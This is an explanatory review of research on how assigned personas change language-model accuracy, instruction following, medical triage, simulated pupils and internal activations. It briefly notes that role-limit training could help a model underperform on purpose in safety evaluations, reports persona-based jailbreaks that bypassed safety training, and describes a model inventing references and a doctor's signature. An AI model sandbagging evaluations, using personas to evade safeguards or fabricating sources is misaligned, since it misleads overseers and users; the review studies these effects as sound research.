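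Ordinary training of this kind doesn't include personas, so it doesn't guarantee the same result when a user adds one later. Oh and colleagues' remedy, PerMix-RLVR, adds a persona to every training problem, chosen at random from a pool of 25 that includes an anxious person, a Zen master and Harry Potter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic and tested it on 500 harder problems under 16 other personas. The last column shows how consistently the model kept to its persona in a separate role-play test, as scored by two judge models.

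| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Checked answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 3.06 |
| Checked answers with personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 3.41 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy but barely narrowed the spread across personas. The gap between the best and worst personas fell from 17.4 points to 15.6, and the standard deviation stayed at 3.8. On easy coding problems, ordinary training slightly lowered the worst-to-best ratio, which means the relative gap widened. Training with personas mixed in reduced the gap to 7.6 points. These results are decent evidence that mixing in personas helps, but much weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that training on checked answers by itself makes models less sensitive to personas.

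The broader claim rests mostly on a comparison of released models, in which the Qwen3 family was steadier than Llama or Gemma. But model size also matters. On the same 500 problems, the worst-to-best ratio was 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B, close to the 0.97 for Qwen3-32B. On a harder competition set, Llama 3.3 70B was marginally steadier than Qwen3-32B, although Llama's training, according to Oh and colleagues, didn't use checked answers in this way.

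Oh and colleagues describe a loss of fidelity to the persona. In comparisons between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, their judge found Llama more like a kindergartener 50% of the time and Qwen more like one 33% of the time. These two models differ in far more than whether they were trained to reason. In the controlled experiment, fidelity fell only slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, and the average across all five role-play measures rose slightly.

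Their sample answers to a question about the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3) show what fidelity means here. The correct answer is $3\sqrt{13}$. Playing a kindergartener, the original model replied, "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10." After ordinary training, it began the same way, then used Pythagoras' theorem and stopped at $\sqrt{117}$, which is correct but unsimplified. The model trained with personas also reached $\sqrt{117}$, then explained that a friend had told it how to simplify this to $3\sqrt{13}$.

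Oh and colleagues present the helpful friend's reply as a success because it gives the right answer and keeps the persona's voice. Under RoleCapBench, the same reply would count as leakage, and the right standard depends on the product.

### Pupils that know too much

Some products need a model to play a pupil who really is confused. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including practice for trainee teachers, software in which a student learns by teaching a simulated classmate, and trials of new exam questions. The paper uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty that a model can't unlearn a method in order to play someone who never learned it. An ordinary tutor doesn't have this problem, because it should know the answer, even if it shouldn't always reveal it.

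Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied a teacher-training system with a simulated third-grader called Raphael. Raphael doesn't know how to borrow in subtraction, so in every column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and thinks 325 − 74 is 351. The teacher has to discover this error by asking questions. When one teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, the model answered 295. That is correct, but it ruins the exercise because Raphael's method gives 315.

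Across 130 conversations in three such scenarios, pupils most often departed from their profiles by showing too much knowledge or skill. This accounted for 67% of the violations in Raphael's scenario. Xu and colleagues selected only conversations with at least one violation, so these figures don't measure how often a teacher would encounter one.

Some violations went the other way. Asked to take 70 from 120, one simulated pupil said "I don't know", though its profile called for a confident 150. RoleCapBench can't detect this problem because it marks "idk" and a wrong letter alike. A model could get a perfect above-role score by refusing everything, but a trainee teacher would learn very little from it. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, a useful simulated pupil has to make the same mistake consistently wherever it applies. *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on training such simulators, cites research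 in which instructors found simulated students too attentive and too sophisticated in their language. It also lists inconsistency between turns as a flaw.

If simulated pupils get nearly everything right, exam publishers can't use their answers to separate hard questions from easy ones. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classrooms of mixed ability on 631 maths questions and compared the share of correct answers with real results. The best correlations were 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker maths simulate pupils better, but this doesn't always hold. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B solve about the same share of the questions without a role (83% and 81%), but their correlations for grade 8 were 0.72 and 0.44.

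### Assistants that play down what they know

A kindergartener persona that knows only the numbers up to ten works well as a simulated pupil but not as a homework helper. A company might make the character in a children's learning app a fellow pupil because that seems friendly, and get refusals or mistakes on questions the model could answer. Companion apps run a similar risk, because a scatterbrained teenage character may be harmless in a story, but users also ask such characters about medicines and money. Models that abstained from answering under disabled and religious personas failed in the same way, though those personas gave them less reason to act as if they couldn't answer.

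Descriptions of low effort may reduce accuracy more than descriptions of low knowledge. In Oh and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.8% on the 500 maths problems as a kindergartener and 67.5% when told it was "dumb and lazy". With the other 14 personas, it scored between 71.3% and 72.6%. Few developers would write "lazy", but many might write "laid-back" or "keeps it short", and they would have to test whether those words also reduce accuracy.

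Milička and colleagues raise a larger worry, that a model told to imitate a human expert will reproduce human limits even if it could do better. Their experiment involved toddlers, so it only weakly supports a claim about experts. The flat scores on RoleCapBench suggest that a job title alone seldom limits a model's performance. That could change if developers train models to stay within a role's limits so that they simulate pupils better. Sarapat and colleagues warn that this training could also make it easier for a model to underperform on purpose in a safety evaluation, where testers need to see its full ability.

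### From small models to frontier models

The RoleCapBench models have 4 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading products. The result for the bare role probably holds for larger models, because two Gemma models with 26 and 31 billion parameters also scored about the same in every role. The results for the stricter prompts are less certain to hold, because Sarapat and colleagues tried those prompts only on the small models, where Gemma and OLMo responded in completely different ways despite their similar size. Injection also requires control over the start of the model's reasoning, which many commercial services don't offer.

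Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence on stronger models. They took moments when a simulated pupil running on GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge, and replayed them with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.5. The more capable models generally broke the pupil's profile less often. The choice of moments could explain part of this pattern, because GPT-5.3-chat had already failed at every one, which makes the other models look better by comparison. But it can't explain why GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4o. The pupils also had long, explicit profiles of what they knew and didn't know, so stronger models may simply be better at following detailed instructions.

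GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile more often when the teacher's question followed a conversation (70% to 90% of attempts) than when it got the question on its own (61.7%). A developer who tests a simulated pupil with single questions will therefore probably overestimate how well it keeps to its profile.

Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". High effort helped slightly on isolated questions and hurt slightly in conversations. Human reviewers disagreed with about one in five of the automated verdicts they checked, so such a small harm may not be real. But the results give no sign that more reasoning would stop Raphael from learning to subtract.

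## Paired tests on real user requests and professional judgement

Unlike exam questions, most of what people ask chatbots to write has no answer key. A treatment guideline can be accurate but shallow, or detailed but full of invented sources, so researchers have to judge these qualities separately. Personas seem to change this kind of work much more than they change multiple-choice scores. In the largest paired test, personas made the content look more expert in most models and made every model more likely to break simple instructions about form.

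### Real requests with and without the role

For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for ones in which a user gave the model a role and then asked for substantial work. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and discarded requests that made no sense without the role. The main analysis used about 1,340 pairs per model. The role was part of the user's request, for example "as a data scientist", so the results may not carry over to roles in system prompts.

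They then added the same one to three formal requirements to both versions, such as a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Software checked each response and passed it only if it met every requirement.

The other qualities needed a judge. For each request, a language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions per quality without seeing the role. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, applied the same questions to both responses, and the share of passes was converted to a score from 1 to 5. Qwen3.5-397B also played the user in follow-up turns, so each conversation ran for three to five exchanges.

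| Model | Met all formal requirements | Expert depth | Procedure | Domain correctness | Avoiding unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +19.8 | +13.7 | +6.1 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +18.5 | +12.5 | +6.6 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +19.6 | +12.5 | +8.0 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +19.3 | +16.1 | +9.1 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.5 | +0.91 |
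| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +10.5 | +3.9 | +1.6 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +1.0 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −0.84 |

The last four columns show each change as a percentage of the top score of 5, so a gain of 20 percentage points is about one point on the scale. "Procedure" means the response is complete and usable, with working code or a full plan instead of an outline.

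### More broken instructions in every model

With a persona, the share of responses that met all the formal requirements fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, to between 52% and 60%. This is the firmest result in the study, because it appears in all eight models and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest drop, but it also started lowest.

The largest drops were for requirements that apply throughout the text, such as required or forbidden words and length limits, and for fixed closing phrases. Drops were smaller for layout requirements, such as titles and section labels. In one example, a user wants a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and the response must not contain commas. Without a role, the model gives only the expression and passes. As an "analyst", it adds an introduction,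 an explanation and a note saying that the expression has no commas, as instructed, but the response fails because the added text contains four commas.

In an analysis of about 33,000 checks, the odds of meeting a requirement with a persona were 0.124 times the odds without one. Length doesn't seem to explain this drop, although longer answers have more chances to break a requirement, for example by including a comma. Adjusting for the length of the first response changed the figure only to 0.127. Ji and colleagues think the explanatory style that a role encourages competes with the formal requirements.

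The study has no equivalent of Gupta and colleagues' "Human" baseline, so some of the drop could come from the added wording itself. A few neutral words would be unlikely to cause a 20-point drop, but another group should try to replicate a result this large.

### Gains in expert depth

Expert depth rose significantly in six of the eight models. Llama's gain was too small to rule out chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none. For example, the depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 on a request for a framework and code to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the response describes a generic prediction pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added, it deals with the rarity of sepsis in the data and shows clinicians why the software flagged a patient. It also warns that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis,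 can be dangerous after a brain injury.

The same request asked for exactly eight sentences, which left little room for all that. The judge was instructed to ignore formal requirements when scoring depth, so a response could exceed a length limit and still get full credit for the extra material. Exceeding length limits may therefore explain some of the gain in depth and some of the loss in instruction following.

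Longer answers account for much of the gain in depth. For the Qwen models, adjusting for length reduced the average gain in depth from 0.97 to 0.36 points on the five-point scale, and the gain in procedure from 0.69 to 0.21. Both adjusted gains were still statistically significant, so the role did more than make the answers longer.

### The cardiologist's guideline

Ji and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a request for a brief emergency-department guideline on acute decompensated heart failure, a sudden worsening in which fluid builds up and the heart can't pump enough blood. The response must contain no commas and start with a title in double angle brackets.

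Without a role, the model writes a plain list that includes monitoring kidney function. The answer follows both rules and scores 5.0 for reliability, but its content could be found in any medical textbook. When given the role of a cardiologist, the model discusses hypoperfusion (too little blood reaching the organs), and its expertise score rises to 5.0. But it starts with an ordinary heading instead of the bracketed title and includes a fabricated reference, which lowers its reliability score to 3.4.

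A doctor who checked the reference might still prefer the cardiologist's version, even though a program that checked for the brackets would reject it. This example is clearer than a typical case because titles were among the more stable requirements and most responses contained no fabricated reference.

### How much unsupported detail personas add

According to the abstract, personas increase "unsupported real-world specificity", meaning citations, statistics, web addresses, names and quotations with no basis in the prompt or conversation. Nobody checked whether these details were true, so a correct statistic recalled from training could count against a response as much as an invented one.

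The average changes are small, ranging from −2.45 to +0.91 points, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. Direct comparisons look worse for personas. A judge shown both responses and asked which had less unsupported detail chose the persona's response only 22% to 36% of the time in the six models with such results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 weren't among them. The two findings are compatible, because average scores were already above 4.6 out of 5 without a persona. A persona's response may often contain slightly more unsupported detail without its score falling much.

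The average difference disappeared in the Qwen models once the analysis controlled for answer length, so Ji and colleagues attribute it to the extra elaboration that a role encourages. This explanation seems right, but it doesn't help someone reading the longer answer. A developer could ask for shorter answers, but a persona makes a model more likely to break some instructions, including length limits.

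The unsupported details can be serious. The researchers sorted 321 failures, which came from 7.3% of Qwen3.5-397B's responses with a persona. About a third involved unsupported statistics, and a quarter involved names of people, products or institutions. In an extreme case, a user asked for a medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused because the images didn't exist. As a "medical researcher", it made up X-ray measurements and, later in the conversation, a journal article and the signature of a "Dr. A. Vance". Its depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0, while its score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5.0 to 2.6. A refusal gets very low marks for depth and full marks for avoiding unsupported detail, so personas that reduce refusals will shift both scores.

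Invented details can also carry over into later turns. The Qwen models' scores for avoiding such details fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and did not recover, partly because each score covered the whole conversation so far. Five turns are too few to reveal much about role drift, the weakening of a persona over a long conversation.

### Model judges and simulated users

Personas tend to make answers longer, more specific and more authoritative, and model judges can favour all three qualities even when they don't make an answer better. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this bias using pairs of answers that people had already compared. They added one such quality to the answer people had judged worse, reduced it in the better one, and counted how often a judge that had first picked the better answer switched to the other.

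| Judge | Longer answer | Cited authority | Concrete detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 12.5% |

These judges are older than the one in the persona study, and stronger models generally did better. A checklist should also help, because the judge only has to check whether an answer mentions a specific risk, instead of deciding which answer is better overall. Three human annotators applied the same checklists to 100 pairs and agreed with the Qwen judge about as well as with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.60 to 0.70 between each annotator and the judge, and 0.62 among the annotators. This is good evidence that the checklist questions are clear, but it doesn't establish that a cardiologist would approve of the answers.

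One comparison suggests that the depth score partly measures how expert an answer sounds. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 3.55 with a persona, while GPT-5.4 scored 3.45 without one, but the persona probably didn't make the small model a better expert than GPT-5.4.

Ji and colleagues also had four judges score the same 200 pairs of responses, all written by Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the persona's effect in points on the five-point scale.

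| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Avoiding unsupported detail | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

All four judges scored procedure clearly higher with the persona, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored depth barely higher. The judges disagreed on whether the persona made the content more or less correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss in domain correctness is therefore weak evidence that a role damages its knowledge, and Qwen's gains are no more reliable. Sonnet's loss in procedure is easier to believe, though the other judges never scored its responses.

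The size of the gain in depth is also uncertain. With the same judge and the same model, it was 0.96 points in the full data and 0.35 in these 200 pairs. If the pairs were a random sample, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

In both conditions, the simulated user's instructions describe a role-playing conversation and name the persona. The simulated user may therefore steer the version without a role towards the same role in later turns, which would hide some of the persona's effect. The two conversations also diverge after the first response, so the user may ask easier questions in one than in the other. Between 88% and 95% of the conversations ran to the maximum length, whereas a real user might have left or complained about the commas.

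### Medical personas and the decision to send someone to hospital

Medicine offers a better check on professional judgement, because many cases have a known outcome or a reference decision. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models built for clinical use, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt assigned the model the role of an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a "helpful assistant", or no role at all. The model then decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department.

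The 1,466 emergency cases were patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain). The medical roles improved accuracy on these cases by about 20 percentage points. On 201 routine cases, they reduced it by about 10 percentage points.

Calibration followed the same pattern. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

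$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. With a medical role, this error fell by about 20 points on the emergency cases and rose on the routine ones.

A tendency to answer "emergency" could explain much of this. The medical roles made such answers more common overall, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 suspected stroke patients need emergency care, but only 20 of 100 routine patients do. If a role changes the answer from "routine" to "emergency" for 20 typical patients in each group, it corrects 18 answers in the first group and makes 2 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 16. In the second group it corrects 4 and makes 16 wrong, a net loss of 12. Accuracy changes in both groups even though the model is no better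 at telling the patients apart. Calibration can improve in the same way, because the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks when an overconfident model is right more often.

Abdullahi and colleagues call personas "behavioral priors", which fits this reading. A lean towards emergency care may be right for a stroke unit, since missing a stroke is worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The same prompt in a family doctor's app could send many people to hospital who don't need to go. Abdullahi and colleagues didn't test a family-doctor role, which might have had the opposite effect.

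Adding "bold" or "cautious" to the physician role didn't reliably control this tendency. The 72-billion-parameter model answered "emergency" in 72% of cases as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, while the figures for MedGemma 27B were 85% and 87%. It isn't obvious which answer counts as cautious, since a cautious doctor might send more people to hospital or might hesitate to call a case an emergency.

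### Specialist roles that give a hint

A role can also give away part of the answer, as some narrow expert roles may have done on benchmarks. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, asked models to sort hospital discharge notes into 17 broad groups of disease. Assigning the specialty that matched the correct group raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models, but choosing that specialty, such as cardiology for heart disease, requires knowing the disease group in advance.

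The hint isn't necessarily unfair, because a hospital usually knows which department a patient is in. A mismatched specialty also did little harm. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the no-role result for the Qwen models, and within about two points for instruction-tuned Gemma models. The models seem to have relied mostly on the notes.

Without a hint of this kind, doctor roles have done little to raise medical exam scores. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) tested seven doctor roles on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and found no significant improvement. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) found that a "practicing physician" role lowered accuracy in small models, by as much as 21.5 points for Phi-3 Mini. But the test cut off every reply after ten tokens, so a model that began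 by introducing itself as a physician might never have reached its answer.

### What clinicians preferred

Abdullahi and colleagues also tested the models on 466 patient questions that invite unsafe advice. In each one, the patient has no access to proper care and a friend has said that a course of action is fine. Three clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which had come from a medical role. When they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role's answer for safety 77.5% of the time. They also preferred the medical role's reasoning about emergency care decisions 59.2% of the time, but their confidence was low in 95.9% of those judgements.

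The clinicians were co-authors of the paper and saw only 50 pairs for each task. Those pairs came from cases where all three model judges had agreed, half in favour of the medical role and half against. The 77.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often clinicians would prefer a medical role in ordinary use. It also doesn't clearly support the model judges' choices, because if the clinicians had always agreed with them, the medical role would have won half the time, unless the confident judgements came mostly from one half of the sample.

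Some results also ran against the averages. On questions that could lead a model to practise medicine without a licence, the model judges rated one 70-billion-parameter model safer and more helpful with no role than with the role of emergency physician. This may be because a model that has been told it is a physician is less likely to say that it isn't one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues got the opposite result from a smaller group of raters. Qwen3.5-27B responded to health conversations about bones, joints and muscles with no role, as a specialist in the matching field or as a specialist in a different one. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the responses blind. Excluding ties, the two raters preferred no role to the matching specialty by 41 to 23 and to the wrong specialty by 50 to 20. In the paper's summary of their comments, the role brings "diagnostic focus at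 the price of invented authority", which is close to what happened with the cardiologist's guideline.

The evidence against the matching role is thin. It comes from two people rating the same 38 cases, and the resident's preference was only 19 to 13. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the disagreement between the studies. An authoritative tone can help talk someone out of a dangerous plan, but it may be less welcome when a patient wants an explanation.

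### When the right answer depends on viewpoint

For some tasks, the only standard is the judgement of particular people. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, used four such tasks from Netflix, which human annotators had labelled using the company's guidelines. Two of the tasks are to judge whether a user's query, or a model's response, breaks the rules on sensitive content. The researchers gave an unnamed commercial model 1,500 personas from a public role-play dataset and measured how well its yes-or-no answers matched the human labels.

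They used macro-F1, which gives both answers equal weight. For "yes", precision $P$ is the share of the model's "yes" answers that the annotators also labelled "yes", and recall $R$ is the share of the annotators' "yes" labels that the model found. These combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If 90% of the labels are "no", a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

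On one of the sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 with the worst persona to 0.792 with the best. Dong and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent error is a mismatch in reasoning style. The range is good evidence that a persona can greatly change this kind of judgement, but much weaker evidence that personas improve it.

Without a persona, the same model scored 0.901 on one sensitivity task and 0.622 on the other, and it is unclear from the paper which task was used to test the 1,500 personas. If it was the first, even the best persona did worse than none. If it was the second, the best persona raised the score by 0.17 and the worst lowered it by 0.21. On another task, judging whether a recommended title suits the query, the model scored 0.513 without a persona. With personas, its scores ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65 and clustered near 0.45, so a persona picked at random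 would probably have made the model worse at this task.

Some of the best persona's lead is also luck, because it was chosen as the top scorer out of 1,500. The researchers suggest training a model to pick a suitable persona for each query, but they haven't built one.

A role could still help with tasks like these, because two annotators may agree on what a joke says but disagree about whether it breaks a rule. A role such as "strict policy enforcer" shifts the model's threshold for what counts as a violation, as political personas seemed to do for hate speech, so it helps only if the annotators were strict too. This reason doesn't extend to algebra problems, because their answers don't depend on viewpoint.

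Professional writing depends on both the facts and the reader. The facts about heart failure are the same for everyone, but the choice of facts for a one-page guideline depends on who will read it, and a prompt can indicate this briefly with the word "cardiologist". *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found a trade-off between expert depth and clarity in GPT-4o mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring the answers. When software chose a suitable expert role for each question, the score for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Averaged over the six qualities that the judge scored, the advantage of these roles on requests for advice was only about 0.03 points.

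These gains are small, and a developer who knows what a good answer should contain can ask for it directly. A prompt for the heart failure guideline could ask for warning signs, drug doses and reasons to call a specialist, without mentioning a cardiologist. Ji and colleagues didn't compare their roles with such instructions, so it is unclear how much of the extra depth requires a persona.

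## Measurements inside the model

Comparing answers can show that a persona changed a model's output, but not how. Researchers can also record the numbers an open-weight model computes as it writes. They have found traces of assigned roles in these numbers, and can sometimes strengthen or weaken a role by changing the numbers. They know much less about why a persona makes some answers right and others wrong.

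### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. Each layer updates the list in turn, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. If the list had only two numbers, it would be a point on a map, and a direction would be a fixed combination of changes, such as two steps east for every step north. Directions in real activations work the same way, with one dimension for each number in the list.

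Researchers can measure how far a model's activations extend along a direction. They can also add the direction to the activations while the model generates text, which is called steering. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this approach to character traits in 2025. According to Lu and colleagues, Chen's team derived "persona vectors" from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers can use the vectors to detect when further training has changed a model's character. A trait differs from a role, though, since a lawyer can be sycophantic or blunt.

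### Building a role vector

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues applied the idea to occupations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the others. They built each role's vector in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with the role prompt, and software records its activations.
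2. The model answers the same question with its default prompt, and software subtracts those activations from the first set.
3. A judge model scores from 0 to 3 how well the first answer fits the role. Answers that score below 2 are dropped, and the rest count in proportion to their scores.
4. Software averages the differences for the role's own field and for other fields separately, then takes the midpoint, so that the 75 outside questions don't swamp the other 15.

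For a set of questions $Q$, with score $s_i$ and activations $h_i$ for question $i$, this gives

$$v_Q = \frac{\sum_{i \in Q} s_i\,(h_i^{\text{role}} - h_i^{\text{default}})}{\sum_{i \in Q} s_i}, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{own}} + \tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{other}}$$

Here is an invented example for a lawyer, with two numbers per activation.

| Question | Role prompt | Default prompt | Difference | Score |
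|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, first question | (6, 3) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | 3 |
| Law, second question | (2, 5) | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Cookery | (1, 4) | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Gardening | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) | 1 (dropped) |

The weighted average for law is [3 × (4, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1)] ÷ 5, or (2, 1). The only remaining question from another field gives (0, 1). The role vector is the midpoint of the two, (1, 1).

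The real vectors were very consistent. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built each one 30 times, and every version was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other role. Even the vectors for the mergers lawyer and the law professor, who share a subject, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The vectors were also small, about a tenth as long as a typical activation.

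### What the vector does to the answers

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then removed the role prompt and added the vector while the model wrote. An answer counted as a success if the judge found it coherent and fully in role. In Qwen, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, a gain of 22.8 points before rounding. Rates were low overall because most questions were outside the role's field, such as a company law question for a cashier, and gave the model little reason to sound like the role. Adding a random vector of the same length made no reliable difference, so the gain was specific to the role vector.

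In Llama, the best gain was 7.0 points, and it appeared only when the model always picked its most probable token. Llama's vectors were nearly as consistent as Qwen's, so a vector can identify a role reliably without giving much control over it. The researchers didn't find out why control was weak in Llama. A vector for answering in French, built the same way, also failed in Llama, though it worked in Qwen.

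Steering alone never beat writing the role in the prompt. In Qwen, the two methods performed about equally overall, but on questions from the role's own field, the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the steering vector 55.6%. In most settings, using both raised success by 5 to 8 points over the prompt alone, but made responses somewhat less coherent.

The six role vectors share a common part. In Qwen, this shared part made up 36% to 76% of a vector's squared length but produced a gain of only 4.4 points by itself, compared with 16.9 for the remainder. The shared part may reflect a general shift that comes with playing any role. None of these tests measured whether the answers were correct.

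### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how roles differ from the model's default character. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five different prompts per role. They then averaged the activations from answers that were in character and looked for the direction along which the roles varied most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as a ghost or a bard were at one end of this direction, and roles such as a reviewer or a consultant were at the other, close to the default assistant.

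The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across other roles. Steering models away from the assistant made them take roles more literally. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose in two of the models.

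Conversation alone can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models near their default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. So did emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models seem to have responded to each message more than they drifted steadily, although the messages themselves depended on the earlier conversation.

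To limit this movement, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading $\tau$ along the axis $v$ and corrected the activations $h$ whenever they fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the reading along the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5, software raises a reading of 3 by adding 2 along the axis and leaves a reading of 6 unchanged.

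Lu and colleagues tested the limit on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, which had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school arithmetic and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. The result is good evidence that the limit does little damage to ability, but it doesn't establish that moving away from the assistant causes mistakes.

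The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the assistant doesn't determine behaviour. The three models either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off, so results may differ for reasoning models.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found more evidence that an assigned role builds on the assistant instead of replacing it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each ideally linked to one recognisable idea. Gemma 3 4B played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy, and also wrote stories with characters of its own. Many of the features active in the default assistant were also active in the personas, but almost none were active in the story characters. Features for tone and subject matter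 appeared mostly in the middle and later layers. The evidence about the latest layer studied is limited, because only two of the features that survived filtering there could restore assistant-like behaviour.

### Why roles fade

Role drift can start early in a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". Within eight rounds, the copy under test followed its own prompt noticeably less and had begun to adopt the other copy's instructions.

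Li and colleagues suspected that models drift from their system prompts because of the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model computes the next one. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt held steady within each turn but dropped sharply between turns. They note that this is only a correlation between falling attention and drift. Their remedy, which increases attention to the system prompt, balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives did, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

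Fading attention to the prompt may not be the only reason a role weakens. If it were, a role should hold steady when software adds the role vector at every token and there is no role prompt to attend to. In the 30-turn conversations that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran with Qwen, the average role score under a prompt fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five. With the vector alone, it fell from 2.42 to 2.32, and they couldn't distinguish the two rates of decline. Adding the vector to the prompt gave a higher starting score than the prompt alone (2.62) but about the same final score (2.21). With only 18 conversations per condition, these results are not conclusive.

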